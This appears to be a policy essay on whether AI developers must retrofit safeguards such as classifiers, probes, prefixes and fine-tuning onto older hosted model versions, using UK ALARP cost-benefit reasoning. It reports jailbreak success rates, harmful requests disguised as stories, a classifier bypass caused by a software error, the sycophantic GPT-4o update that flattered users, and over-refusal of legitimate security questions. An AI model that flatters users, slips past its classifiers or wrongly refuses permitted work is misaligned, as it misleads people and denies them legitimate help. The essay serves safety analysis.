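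A probe's low cost would not justify a developer in ignoring its weaknesses. When Kramár and colleagues had another AI model disguise harmful requests inside stories, their chosen probe missed 42% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to look for attacks, missed 21%. Using the probe first and sending Flash the 8% of requests with the least certain probe results produced a lower overall error than either achieved alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. A probe is therefore more cost-effective as the first stage of a system than as the whole of it.

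A heavier alternative also reuses the main model's computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues copied a model's last layer and retrained the copy as a classifier, leaving the model itself unchanged. The retrained layer detected harmful requests about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size, at an illustrative overhead of 4.25%. Like a probe, it has to be fitted to each version of the model. The researchers had not tested it against attackers trying to defeat it.

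### Prefixes and small add-on weights

Classifiers and probes stop bad answers but don't change how the model would have answered. To change the answers without retraining the whole model, a developer can add a small trained component.

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch for the period between major releases, when customers keep using a model with known flaws. The patch is a prefix of 50 artificial tokens, each a list of learned numbers, that the system places before every request. The model's weights stay fixed.

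They train the prefix in two steps with the help of a safer model. First the old model, with the prefix attached, learns to imitate the safer model's answers. Then the prefix learns from pairs of answers, one from each model, to make the safer answer more likely than the old one. The method needs only the safer model's text, not its weights, and the two models can come from different families. A developer about to release a safer successor can therefore use it to train prefixes for its old versions, which makes a retrofit easier.

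On Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the prefix amounted to 0.003% of the model's parameters. It took 1.7 hours to train, added 2.5% overhead when the model ran, and reduced a measure of toxic language by 69%. Arif and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a common method that inserts small sets of trainable weights into the model's layers. A LoRA adapter reduced toxicity by 73% but took 2.3 hours to train and added 24% overhead. A developer can usually avoid that overhead by merging the adapter into the model, but this produces new weights and so a new version.

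Arif and colleagues worked with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and focused mostly on toxic language, gender bias and plainly harmful requests. Frontier models are far larger, and most of the test prompts probably involved less effort than someone seeking help with a weapon would make. The patched models resisted several adaptive jailbreaks about as well as the safer models used to train them, but the hours and percentages show only that patching can take few resources in principle.

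### Further safety training

Safety fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of good refusals and good answers, or on feedback from people or other AI systems about which answers are better. It takes far less computation than training from scratch and adds nothing to the running cost, so r is zero and A is the entire cost.

If a safeguard requires fine-tuning, the developer has to fine-tune every version separately and then retest each one in full, because the training can affect any answer. The fine-tuned version also has to replace the old one, so a customer who asked for a model that wouldn't change loses it, even if the name stays the same.

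A more expensive safeguard inside the model doesn't necessarily protect better. In Anthropic's tests, jailbreaks succeeded against Claude 86% of the time despite its safety training, and adding the first-generation classifiers cut the rate to 4.4%. Kramár and colleagues likewise turned to monitoring because they consider current refusal training too easy to defeat. If an old version's main weakness is jailbreaking, a cheaper safeguard outside the model may protect it more than a change to the model itself.

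### Filtering the original training data

One safeguard on the list, filtering the pretraining data, does require a new model. Developers can use keyword filters or classifiers to remove dangerous material before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. They can't do this for a model that has already learned the material, so there is no retrofit cost to consider.

The nearest substitute for filtering the training data is unlearning, which uses further training to overwrite particular knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum regards unlearning as exploratory. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore what the developer removed, and the model may infer the missing facts from related ones. Filtering also has limits, since a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt and much of the science useful for weapons is also useful for medicine. The main advantage of filtering is that it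 can protect weights after other people have downloaded them, which matters less for a hosted model.

A developer can therefore justifiably defer data filtering to its next pretrained model, but it can't put off addressing the same risk in models it has already released. If it filters a class of pathogens out of the new model's data, a classifier for questions about those pathogens is an obvious partial measure for the old versions.

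### What can go wrong in the installation

Adding a safeguard can also do harm, and the kind of harm depends on whether the safeguard blocks answers or changes them.

A classifier or probe changes an answer only if it raises an alarm. The main effects for customers are that some responses are slower, some requests are refused, and some answers stop partway through. Incomplete answers may be awkward for software that expects a full reply. In a two-stage system, only the small share of requests that reach the second stage have to wait for it.

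A safeguard may wrongly refuse some kinds of requests more often than others. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, because a defender testing a network asks many of the same questions as an attacker. Kramár and colleagues found that their chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests but 6.7% of legitimate security questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the security questions.

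Most wrongful refusals are an inconvenience, and under HSE's rules what customers spend on coping with them doesn't count as the developer's cost. But some create a safety risk, such as when a hospital can't get an answer about a drug or a defender can't get help fixing a network vulnerability. The developer should subtract that risk from the safeguard's benefit B. A low average refusal rate doesn't rule out this risk for customers in medicine or security, so a developer may need a different threshold for them or an exemption for verified users.

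Prefixes, add-on weights and fine-tuning can change every answer, including those on subjects the developer never meant to touch. Arif and colleagues measured this on Llama-2-7B. The unpatched model produced toxic language every time it was given a prompt chosen to provoke it. A patch against toxicity cut the rate to 43% but slightly worsened both of their measures of gender bias, from 0.66 to 0.70 and from 0.63 to 0.69.

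They then trained the same patch further to reduce the bias. The bias fell, but the toxic rate rose from 43% to 58%, even though the team had included toxicity examples in the second round of training. Using two patches side by side gave a toxic rate of 83%, and averaging two separately trained patches returned it to 100%. The 83% result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that patches for different risks combine by "simple concatenation".

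The retrofit did little harm to general ability, with only minor changes on a standard test of knowledge, but it damaged an earlier safety fix. A developer that patches an old version several times therefore has to rerun the tests for every previous patch after each new one, separately for each version. For safeguards that change a model's answers, this testing could easily cost more than the training.

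Adding a classifier requires less retesting of the model, but the complete installation still has to be tested. During the attacks on the prototype, Sharma and colleagues received one report that looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answer, but an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens. The same classifier could work properly on the new model and still let harmful text through on an old one that runs on different software.

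A developer can reduce the risk of installing a blocking safeguard by introducing it in stages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their final system in shadow mode for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before relying on it. A classifier in shadow mode scores real requests without blocking any, so the developer can count the refusals it would have caused and adjust the threshold before customers are affected. The developer can then turn on blocking for a small share of traffic first, and turn it off again if something goes wrong. Given these options, a developer would struggle to justify rejecting a classifier as too risky to install. Fine-tuning is riskier, although the developer can also test the new weights on a small share of traffic.

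### The argument from scarce staff and compute

A better argument for deferral is that few people can do the work. Suppose that only six of the developer's staff understand the new classifier well enough to fit it to a model, attack it and judge the results. The next model is more capable than the three old ones, and most users will soon move to it. While the six work on the old models, they aren't looking for weaknesses in the new one, where a weakness would do more damage. In that case, deferral reduces the total risk, and the developer should choose it even with an unlimited budget.

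A developer can't quickly fix a shortage of specialists with money, because it can't train a new one in two months however much it spends. Epoch AI found that research and development staff already account for 29–49% of the cost of developing frontier models. Computing capacity can run short too. When every chip is in use, a classifier that adds 23.7% to the load slows the service or takes chips away from research, including safety research.

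In British practice, inability to pay doesn't count, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) allows for difficulties in prioritising work, so the developer may be able to treat the scarcity of its six specialists as "time" or "trouble".

The newer designs greatly weaken the argument that safeguards for released models need too much computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If all of that had gone to serving customers, an overhead of 23.7% on every model would have cost as much as $2.4 billion for the quarter, and 1% about $100 million. The real figures would be lower because much of the money goes to research and training, and lower still if only old versions were counted. When a developer can't find 1% more capacity for an old version, it has usually decided to use that capacity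 for something else.

A developer also has plenty of other work it could postpone to make room for a retrofit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. The argument for deferral assumes that a retrofit would displace safety work on the successor, but the developer can choose what to displace, and would have to explain why it could not postpone a less important experiment.

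The staffing argument is harder to dismiss, but it applies to fewer tasks than it seems to. The specialists have to design the classifier for the new model anyway. The engineers who run an old version would connect the classifier to it, and refitting a probe mostly repeats a procedure the specialists have already written down. The specialists' judgement matters most in choosing thresholds and testing the result with attacks, and some of what they learn from attacking one version will apply to the others. A developer that claims to need all six specialists for two months would be describing a different retrofit from the one in the example, one that involves fine-tuning and re-evaluating three models.

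The developer also sets its own deadline. If the specialists need one more week for the old versions, the developer can release the new model a week later and complete both pieces of safety work. Most of the income from a later launch is delayed rather than lost, and HSE would count only the cost of the delay. A developer in a close race might lose some customers for good and could fairly count that income, but it would then be arguing from commercial pressure rather than from the greater safety of working on the successor.

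The remaining argument is about the order of work. If the new model is about to reach millions of people and has a known vulnerability, the specialists should fix that first and then turn to the old versions. This justifies a delay of days or weeks with a set end date. It justifies leaving an old version unprotected until retirement only if the specialists' time remains more valuable elsewhere throughout that period, and the developer would have to show this again each time it chose their next task.

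### The safeguards compared

The table lists retrofits roughly from cheapest to most expensive. It assumes the developer has already designed the safeguard for its next model and that the old version is hosted. The running costs come from different models and experiments, so they give only an order of magnitude.

| Safeguard | How to retrofit it | Relative cost | Does the main model need retraining? |
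|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and usage monitoring | Extend existing access rules and logs to the old version | Very low, mostly staff time for reviews | No |
| Language model with a written instruction | Place it in front of the old version | Very low to set up; up to double the cost of the service to run | No |
| Trained input and output classifiers | Reuse the same classifiers, set a threshold and test the installation | Low to set up; about 24% more computing in the 2025 design | No |
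| Probe with a classifier as second stage | Refit the probe to the version's activations, reuse the classifier and test both | Low to moderate to set up; about 1% more computing | No, only the probe |
| Learned prefix | Train a prefix for each version and retest its answers | Moderate, mainly for testing; 2.5% more computing on a small model | No |
| Small add-on weights (LoRA) | Train an adapter for each version and retest its answers | Moderate, mainly for testing; 24% more computing on a small model unless merged | Only the added weights |
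| Further safety fine-tuning | Train each version further, repeat its evaluations and replace it | High for each version; no extra running cost | Yes, but not from scratch |
| Filtering of pretraining data | None for an existing version | A new training run, up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes, from scratch |

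## How remaining service life changes the calculation

The argument for deferral assumes that old versions are near their end, and developers publish enough dates for anyone to check.

### How long versions stay in service

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists notice and retirement dates but no launch dates. Most older version names contain the snapshot date, and the model can launch up to about three weeks after it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 carries the date 1 November 2025, and Anthropic listed its retirement as "not sooner than" 24 November 2026, which appears to be a year after launch. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations* supply most of the other dates below. Service life here runs from the snapshot or release date to retirement on the developer's own platform.

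| Version | Snapshot or release | Notice | Retirement | Months in service | Successor | Months after successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 Mar 2024 | 19 Feb 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 25 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 13 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 |
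| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sept 2025 | 30 Sept 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 13 June 2023 | 22 Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 40 | GPT-4 Turbo | 30 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 20 | GPT-5 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 | GPT-5.1 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 18 Feb 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |

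Five of the eight last between 12 and 16 months. Google retired four versions of the earlier Gemini 1.5 exactly a year after releasing them. But the range is wide. OpenAI kept gpt-4-0613 for more than three years, while Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks after releasing it on 13 August 2026.

Developers release successors much faster than they retire old versions. Anthropic followed Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4, 4.5, 4.6, 5 and 5.5 by the end of September 2026, one every 3.9 months on average. (The launch dates for the last three assume that Anthropic's "not sooner than" retirement dates fall a year after launch.) OpenAI was faster still, with four dated successors to GPT-5 in under nine months, according to a user's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

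A version therefore spends most of its service life after its successor has been released. Each of the three Sonnet versions in the table had a successor within five months and then stayed in service for another eight and a half to nine and a half months. Anthropic retired Sonnet 3.7 two days after releasing its third successor.

### How many people still use them

Usage presumably falls over those months, but the retirement pages don't say by how much. In September 2025 OpenAI scheduled several old models for shutdown and described them as having "declining usage", but gave no figures.

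Providers are more open about who may still use an old version. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers many of the models on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, new customers can't start using a version marked as legacy, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. Anthropic used to close deprecated versions to new customers, but it now defines a deprecated version only as one it no longer recommends. Closing a version to new customers is a modest safeguard, because anyone who wanted to misuse it would need an account with a history of using it.

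To see what falling usage does to the calculation, suppose that traffic halves every h months. Over the next t months, the version then handles as much traffic as it would in

(h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

months at today's level. With h = 2 and t = 6, this comes to about two and a half months. If harm falls in line with traffic, the benefit of a retrofit is less than half what the calendar suggests. The running cost falls by the same proportion, because a classifier has less text to check, and only the one-off cost of fitting it stays the same.

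Harm from an old version may well fall more slowly than its traffic. Ordinary customers switch to the new version because it is better at their work, but people who find the old one easier to misuse have a reason to stay.

### Whether the end date is fixed

ONR's allowance for plant near closure depends on an "irrevocably fixed" end date, but AI providers mostly promise customers a minimum life. Anthropic's "not sooner than" dates are minimums, and AWS keeps a model on Bedrock for at least 12 months after launching it there. Customers need these minimums to plan for the earliest date a model might be withdrawn, but a safety argument based on remaining life requires a latest date, which providers usually don't set until they give notice.

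Anthropic has sometimes retired a version on its minimum retirement date, as it did with Claude Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4 lasted a month longer than its minimum and Sonnet 4.5 two months longer. The minimum for Haiku 4.5 passed on 15 October 2026, but Anthropic still listed the model as active in early December. Because Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, Haiku 4.5 should last until February 2027 or later. OpenAI's minimum for gpt-4-0314 was a much worse guide. In June 2023 OpenAI said it would retire the model in June 2024 at the earliest, but it did so in March 2026, 21 months after that minimum.

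Google has repeatedly postponed the retirement dates it published for its models. In July 2025 it planned to retire Gemini 2.0 Flash from its cloud platform on 5 February 2026 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2026. A user asking about the 2.0 models in *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, a post on Google's developer forum, had been told they would retire on 31 March, but Google shut them down on 1 June. In April 2026 Google moved the 2.5 models' retirement to 16 October, then announced four weeks before that date that it would serve them "until further notice". A developer that had declined a safeguard for such a model at the start of April, because it had eleven weeks left, would have relied on a date that was postponed twice within six months.

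Retirement dates are firmer once the provider has given notice. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on the date it had announced 60 days earlier. But Anthropic labels its list of dates "tentative", and it deprecated Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026 without setting a retirement date. OpenAI listed one version of a text-to-speech model as shut down on 23 July 2026. In November it listed the same version as still in service, with a new shutdown date in January 2027. OpenAI also offers some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so a version may remain in use after its public retirement.

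Cloud partners set their own retirement schedules. The table compares Anthropic's retirement dates with the latest dates AWS had announced for the same versions by early November 2026.

| Version | Retired by Anthropic | Latest announced date on AWS | Extra months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | 27 Nov 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2026 | 13 Nov 2026 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 Apr 2026 | 27 Nov 2026 | 7 |
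| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 Nov 2026 | 8 Apr 2027 | 4 |

The dates also vary by region. AWS withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from most of its American and European data centres in September 2026 but scheduled the Canadian withdrawal for late November. After that, a customer may still have access through a private arrangement with the model's provider. A cloud provider can also retire a model before its developer does. Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4.1 from its cloud in October 2026, three months before OpenAI. For the ALARP calculation, remaining life has to be counted to the last date the model runs on any server that the developer or its partners control. On that basis, Sonnet 3.7 had a life of nearly 21 months rather than 12.

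The remaining service life must also be short compared with the total. ONR's ten years is less than a quarter of the time the longest-running Magnox reactor operated. Anthropic's usual 60 days' notice of retirement is about 15% of a Sonnet version's life on Anthropic's own platform. OpenAI gave six months' notice of GPT-5's retirement, or 37% of the model's life. If a quarter were the limit for AI too, Anthropic could argue for deferral once it had given notice, provided its cloud partners stopped offering the model at the same time. OpenAI would have to wait until GPT-5 had about four months left.

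### HSE's example with one year left

Even when the end date is firm, someone has to calculate how a short remaining life affects the amount worth spending. In a worked example from HSE, a chemical plant has 25 years left and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year. HSE values the benefit of eliminating that risk by multiplying together the number of people harmed, the value of preventing each harm, the yearly probability of an explosion and the years remaining.

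| Harm | People | Value of preventing each | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

HSE then applies a disproportion factor of 10 because the consequences would be severe. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk. To set a lower limit, it would have to justify a smaller factor.

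If the plant has only one year left, the benefit falls to £9,283 ÷ 25, or about £371, and the ceiling falls to about £3,700. The explosion is as likely as before in any given year and would kill as many people, but many measures that would have been compulsory with 25 years left would be grossly disproportionate.

HSE's example leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. HSE lets companies discount future safety benefits by up to 1.5% a year, and the full rate would lower the 25-year ceiling to about £77,000. Discounting makes almost no difference over the year or two that an AI model version lasts.

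### Where the factor of 10 comes from

The usual factors go back to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, where HSE proposed that costs could be up to three times the benefits when workers were at risk. For members of the public, it proposed a factor of 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from these figures, which are only rules of thumb, and that its inspectors of major hazards use similar ones.

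The people a misused AI model might harm are mostly members of the public, so the factor would be between 2 and 10. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely. In its own example, HSE uses 10 for an explosion with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 because so many people would be hurt. This counts against a developer who argues for 2 because a catastrophe through one old version is very unlikely.

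### The same calculation for an AI model

All the inputs in this example are invented:

- Misuse of a frontier model could cause an event that kills 1,000 people.
- The probability that this happens through the old version is 1 in 100,000 a year.
- A new safeguard would remove 80% of that probability.
- Preventing one death is worth £2 million.
- The old version has six months left.
- The disproportion factor is 10.

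The benefit is 1,000 × £2,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = £8,000. Multiplying this by 10 gives a ceiling of £80,000. If the probability were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the ceiling would be £8 million.

The £2 million is a round number, not an official value. HSE's figure of £1,336,800 dates from 2003. HSE expected its real value to rise with income per head, which was then forecast to grow by about 2% a year. At that rate, it would have reached about £2.1 million by 2026, before inflation. Income has grown more slowly, but prices have risen, so £2 million is a reasonable order of magnitude.

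The AI example also counts only deaths. Injuries make up 28% of the total in HSE's example, and adding them in the same proportion would raise the AI ceiling from £80,000 to about £111,000. HSE also counts the avoided costs of emergency services, evacuation and decontamination, which could be large after a chemical or biological attack. If a safeguard chosen for one danger reduces others, HSE wants all the benefits counted, so a developer that adds a classifier mainly to guard against biological weapons should also count the harm it prevents in other areas.

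The next table shows the ceiling for different probabilities and remaining lives, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly probability through the old version | 2 months left | 6 months left | 12 months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £27,000 | £80,000 | £160,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £270,000 | £800,000 | £1.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | £2.7 million | £8 million | £16 million |

Cutting the remaining life from six months to two divides the ceiling by three. Moving from the highest probability to the lowest divides it by a hundred, and nobody knows which probability is right. A developer that relies on the retirement date is using the input it knows best, but the date affects the ceiling far less than the probability does.

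ONR's limit for accidents that kill 100 people or more is 1 in 100,000 a year. If a similar limit applied to AI, the bottom row's probability of 1 in 1,000 would be a hundred times too high, and still twenty times too high after the safeguard removed 80% of it. The developer would then have to justify keeping the version in service at all, however much it spent on the retrofit.

### How short is short enough

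A retrofit costs A once and then r × M a month in extra computing. Write b for the value of one month's protection, with F as the disproportion factor again. With t months left, the developer may decline the safeguard only if

A + r × M × t > F × b × t.

The running cost and the benefit both grow with t. Remaining life therefore matters only because the one-off cost has to pay for itself before the version goes. As long as F × b is larger than r × M, the developer may decline when the remaining life is shorter than

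t* = A / (F × b − r × M).

In the AI example, F × b is £80,000 ÷ 6, or about £13,300 a month. If connecting a classifier to the old version and testing it costs £50,000, and the classifier adds 1% to a £100,000 monthly computing bill, t* is about four months. The developer would therefore have to fit the classifier if the old version had six months of service left, but could decline if it had two. If the yearly probability were 1 in 1,000, t* would be about one day.

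For a busier version with a bill of £1 million a month, the same figures give a t* of 15 months. This period is longer only because the example assigns both versions the same risk. If more traffic brings more misuse, b rises too.

Because A is small for account checks, a short remaining life is a poor reason to leave them out. It is a much better reason to decline further safety training, where A is nearly the whole cost.

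### What to do about the uncertainty

HSE usually requires a company that claims a measure costs too much to do a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusion still holds.

According to HSE, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. If the company hasn't already used the most cautious value, and the cost exceeds the ceiling by less than that factor, the result isn't compelling evidence that the measure is unreasonable. In the AI example, a £200,000 retrofit costs two and a half times the £80,000 ceiling, so with a factor of 3 uncertainty, the developer couldn't rely on the calculation to refuse it. The cost would have to be above £240,000.

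For AI misuse, a factor of 3 is optimistic. If the probability could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the same rule would require a cost above £8 million. Most retrofits that developers have tried would probably cost much less than that for one version.

One objection to this reasoning is that it could make every safeguard compulsory, because anyone can widen the range by imagining a higher probability. In its guidance, HSE expects the duty-holder to justify the range as well as the central estimate, which partly answers the objection. A developer could narrow the range by testing how much the old version helps with dangerous tasks, counting serious misuse attempts in its logs and asking outside experts. If it does none of this, it has little basis for claiming that the true figure is near the bottom of the range.

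### What determines the benefit

A developer might reply that the probability of harm from an old version must be low because old models are less capable than new ones, and this is often right. Claude 3 Haiku was a small model when Anthropic released it in 2024, and it would probably have given little help to anyone trying to build a biological weapon. Adding a weapons classifier to a model like that has almost no benefit, whether the model has one month of service left or twenty.

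An old model may already be capable enough to be dangerous. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it took the precaution of treating the reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry. GPT-5 doesn't become less capable when OpenAI releases a better model. Someone who wants help with one step of making a weapon needs a model that can do that step, and a more capable model may be no more useful to them.

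Misusers care about how much a model helps them despite its safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model without safeguards would help an attacker succeed in 40% of attempts, and that a new classifier stops 95% of them. The attacker's chance of success is then 2%. Without safeguards, the old model would help the attacker succeed in only 10% of attempts, but its older safeguards stop only half of them, which leaves a 5% chance. The less capable model is now the better choice for the attacker. Before the developer protected the new model, hardly anyone intent on misuse would have used the old one, so a risk estimate for the old model from that time would now be too low.

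A model can also become more useful after release, even if nobody changes its weights. In January 2026, ten weeks after releasing Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Google gave it the Computer Use tool, which lets a model operate software through the screen. Google added the same tool to Gemini 3.5 Flash five weeks after that model's release. Outside developers can also build better software around an old model. So b can rise during a model's remaining life, and a developer that adds tools to released models will find it harder to argue that they are too settled to receive safeguards.

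Some dangers depend little on capability. A chatbot well behind the frontier can still respond badly to someone in a mental-health crisis, reveal private information or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. An old version may be worse in these respects than its successor. Such harms are also more common than catastrophes, so the developer may have seen enough incidents to estimate them properly.

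They can even dominate the calculation. Suppose that a flaw in an old version contributes to one death every two years and that a safeguard would prevent 80% of those deaths. Over the remaining six months, the safeguard is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × £2 million, or £400,000. With a factor of only 2, the ceiling is £800,000, ten times the ceiling for the catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. A developer that considers only whether an old model could help build a weapon may overlook these deaths, which are the stronger reason for a retrofit.

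### When deferral becomes a habit

So far the calculation has covered one safeguard and one old version. A developer that always defers new safeguards to its next model creates a longer gap than one would expect from any single decision.

Suppose the developer releases a new model every G months and keeps each old version for L months after its successor appears. New safeguards become available at random times, spread evenly through the interval between releases. On average, a safeguard waits G/2 months for the next release. The newest of the old versions then runs without it for another L months. If w is the wait in a particular case, the average gap until the last uncovered version has gone is

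(1/G) × ∫₀^G (w + L) dw = G/2 + L.

For the Sonnet models, G is about 3.9 months and L is about 9, so the average gap is about 11 months. Using the later AWS retirement dates raises L to nearly 15 months and the gap to more than 16.

Old versions can stay in service after a new model arrives, so the usual case for deferral is mistaken in counting only the wait for the new model. In the running example, that wait is two months. If the old versions follow the Sonnet pattern, the last of them will run for about nine months after that, or eleven months from now. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, two months of protection would justify spending up to £27,000 on one version, while eleven months would justify about £147,000.

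Several old versions are also in service at once. If the developer releases a version every G months and each lasts T months, the existing versions have a combined average of T²/(2G) months of service left when a new safeguard arrives. With T at 13 and G at 3.9, this is about 22 months of unprotected service across three or four versions. The developer would have to pay the one-off cost for each version, but could spread the design work across them all.

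Deferred safeguards also accumulate. If one useful safeguard becomes available in each release interval and the developer defers them all, a Sonnet version would reach retirement without the last three or so. Even if the developer judged each omission to be small, together they may leave the version well below the current standard, so the developer should also assess them as a group.

L depends on the longest-lived version in the developer's range, which isn't always the new model's immediate predecessor. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still serving a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. OpenAI has scheduled that version for shutdown in January 2027, more than 17 months after GPT-5's release. If OpenAI had built a safeguard only into GPT-5 and later models, part of its service would lack that safeguard until then.

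Releasing models more often does little to close the gap. If Anthropic halved the interval between Sonnet models and kept old versions for as long as before, the average gap would fall by only about one month. Retiring old versions sooner has a much larger effect. Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash five weeks after its successor appeared, so any safeguard that version lacked would not have been missing for long. But Google was then still serving the much older Gemini 2.5 models with no end date.

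## Replacing, rerouting or withdrawing hosted models

If an old industrial plant is too expensive to upgrade, its operator can restrict its operations or close it, but a replacement takes years to build. A developer of hosted models usually has a replacement running already. It can send all requests, or only the dangerous ones, to a newer version without changing the old weights. So even a developer that has proved a retrofit too expensive still has to explain why it keeps users on the old version.

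A developer can also change a hosted model quickly, because one change on its servers reaches every user. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and that month OpenAI replaced its default model in about a day. A mistake reaches users just as quickly. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings and accidentally reduced it on a third, which is meant for questions that need more reasoning. It corrected the error on 4 February, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

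### Five kinds of correction

The usual starting point for classifying these measures is *Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It describes five groups of measures a developer could take if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. The table applies these groups to the three old versions in the running example.

| Correction | Examples | For the three old versions |
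|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block known misusers, or admit only approved users | Admit only customers whose identity the developer has checked |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Cap each customer's prompts per hour |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can take in, stop customers fine-tuning it | Block answers on the most dangerous subjects |
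| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off tools such as web browsing | Stop the versions from browsing or calling other software |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, power off its servers or destroy it | Retire all three early |

The developer can combine these measures to suit the danger. A cap on prompts slows down someone mass-producing misinformation but hardly hinders someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen. An output filter suits the second case better.

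Most of these corrections take something away from a model. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other models mainly as a fallback for customers who lose the one they were using. Since 2023, developers have also substituted models as a safety measure. They have rolled back faulty updates within days and routed individual messages to a different model while keeping the user's chosen model in service.

### Rolling back an update

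OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began reversing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes that had each looked beneficial probably combined to cause this. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers.

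OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night, as an interim measure of the kind ONR encourages, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

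OpenAI did the same with a version of o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it. The update was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

A rollback works only if the previous version is better, so it suits faults that the latest update introduced and the developer notices early. It also removes whatever was good in the update, and it can't add a safeguard that the earlier version never had. A missing safeguard is the usual problem with an old model. The GPT-4o case is still useful evidence of how hard it is to replace a hosted model, because it shows that a developer can change what hundreds of millions of people are using in a few days when it wants to.

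### Swapping the weights behind a name

Many models in OpenAI's API have two names, such as gpt-5 and gpt-5-2025-08-07. The dated name identifies one snapshot, while the undated name is an alias that the provider can point at newer weights. A developer that has trained better refusals into a model can point the alias at the new weights, and customers who use the alias get the update without doing anything.

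OpenAI often updates models without changing their names. In May 2026, for example, it changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API. It can also move people to a model with a different name. When it retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on the successor models.

The swap doesn't reach customers who have pinned their software to a dated snapshot. They do this because a new version may phrase its answers differently, take longer or return text in a format their product can't read. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching, which is a lot of work for a company with many products.

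Some customers stay on an old model even when a newer one is cheaper. When OpenAI gave notice that it would retire a chat version of GPT-4o from its API, the model still had a small number of customers, even though VentureBeat found that it cost twice as much as GPT-5.1 per input token and the same per output token.

Pinning also helps people who misuse models, because someone who finds a way around a snapshot's safeguards can keep requesting that snapshot by name until the developer retires it.

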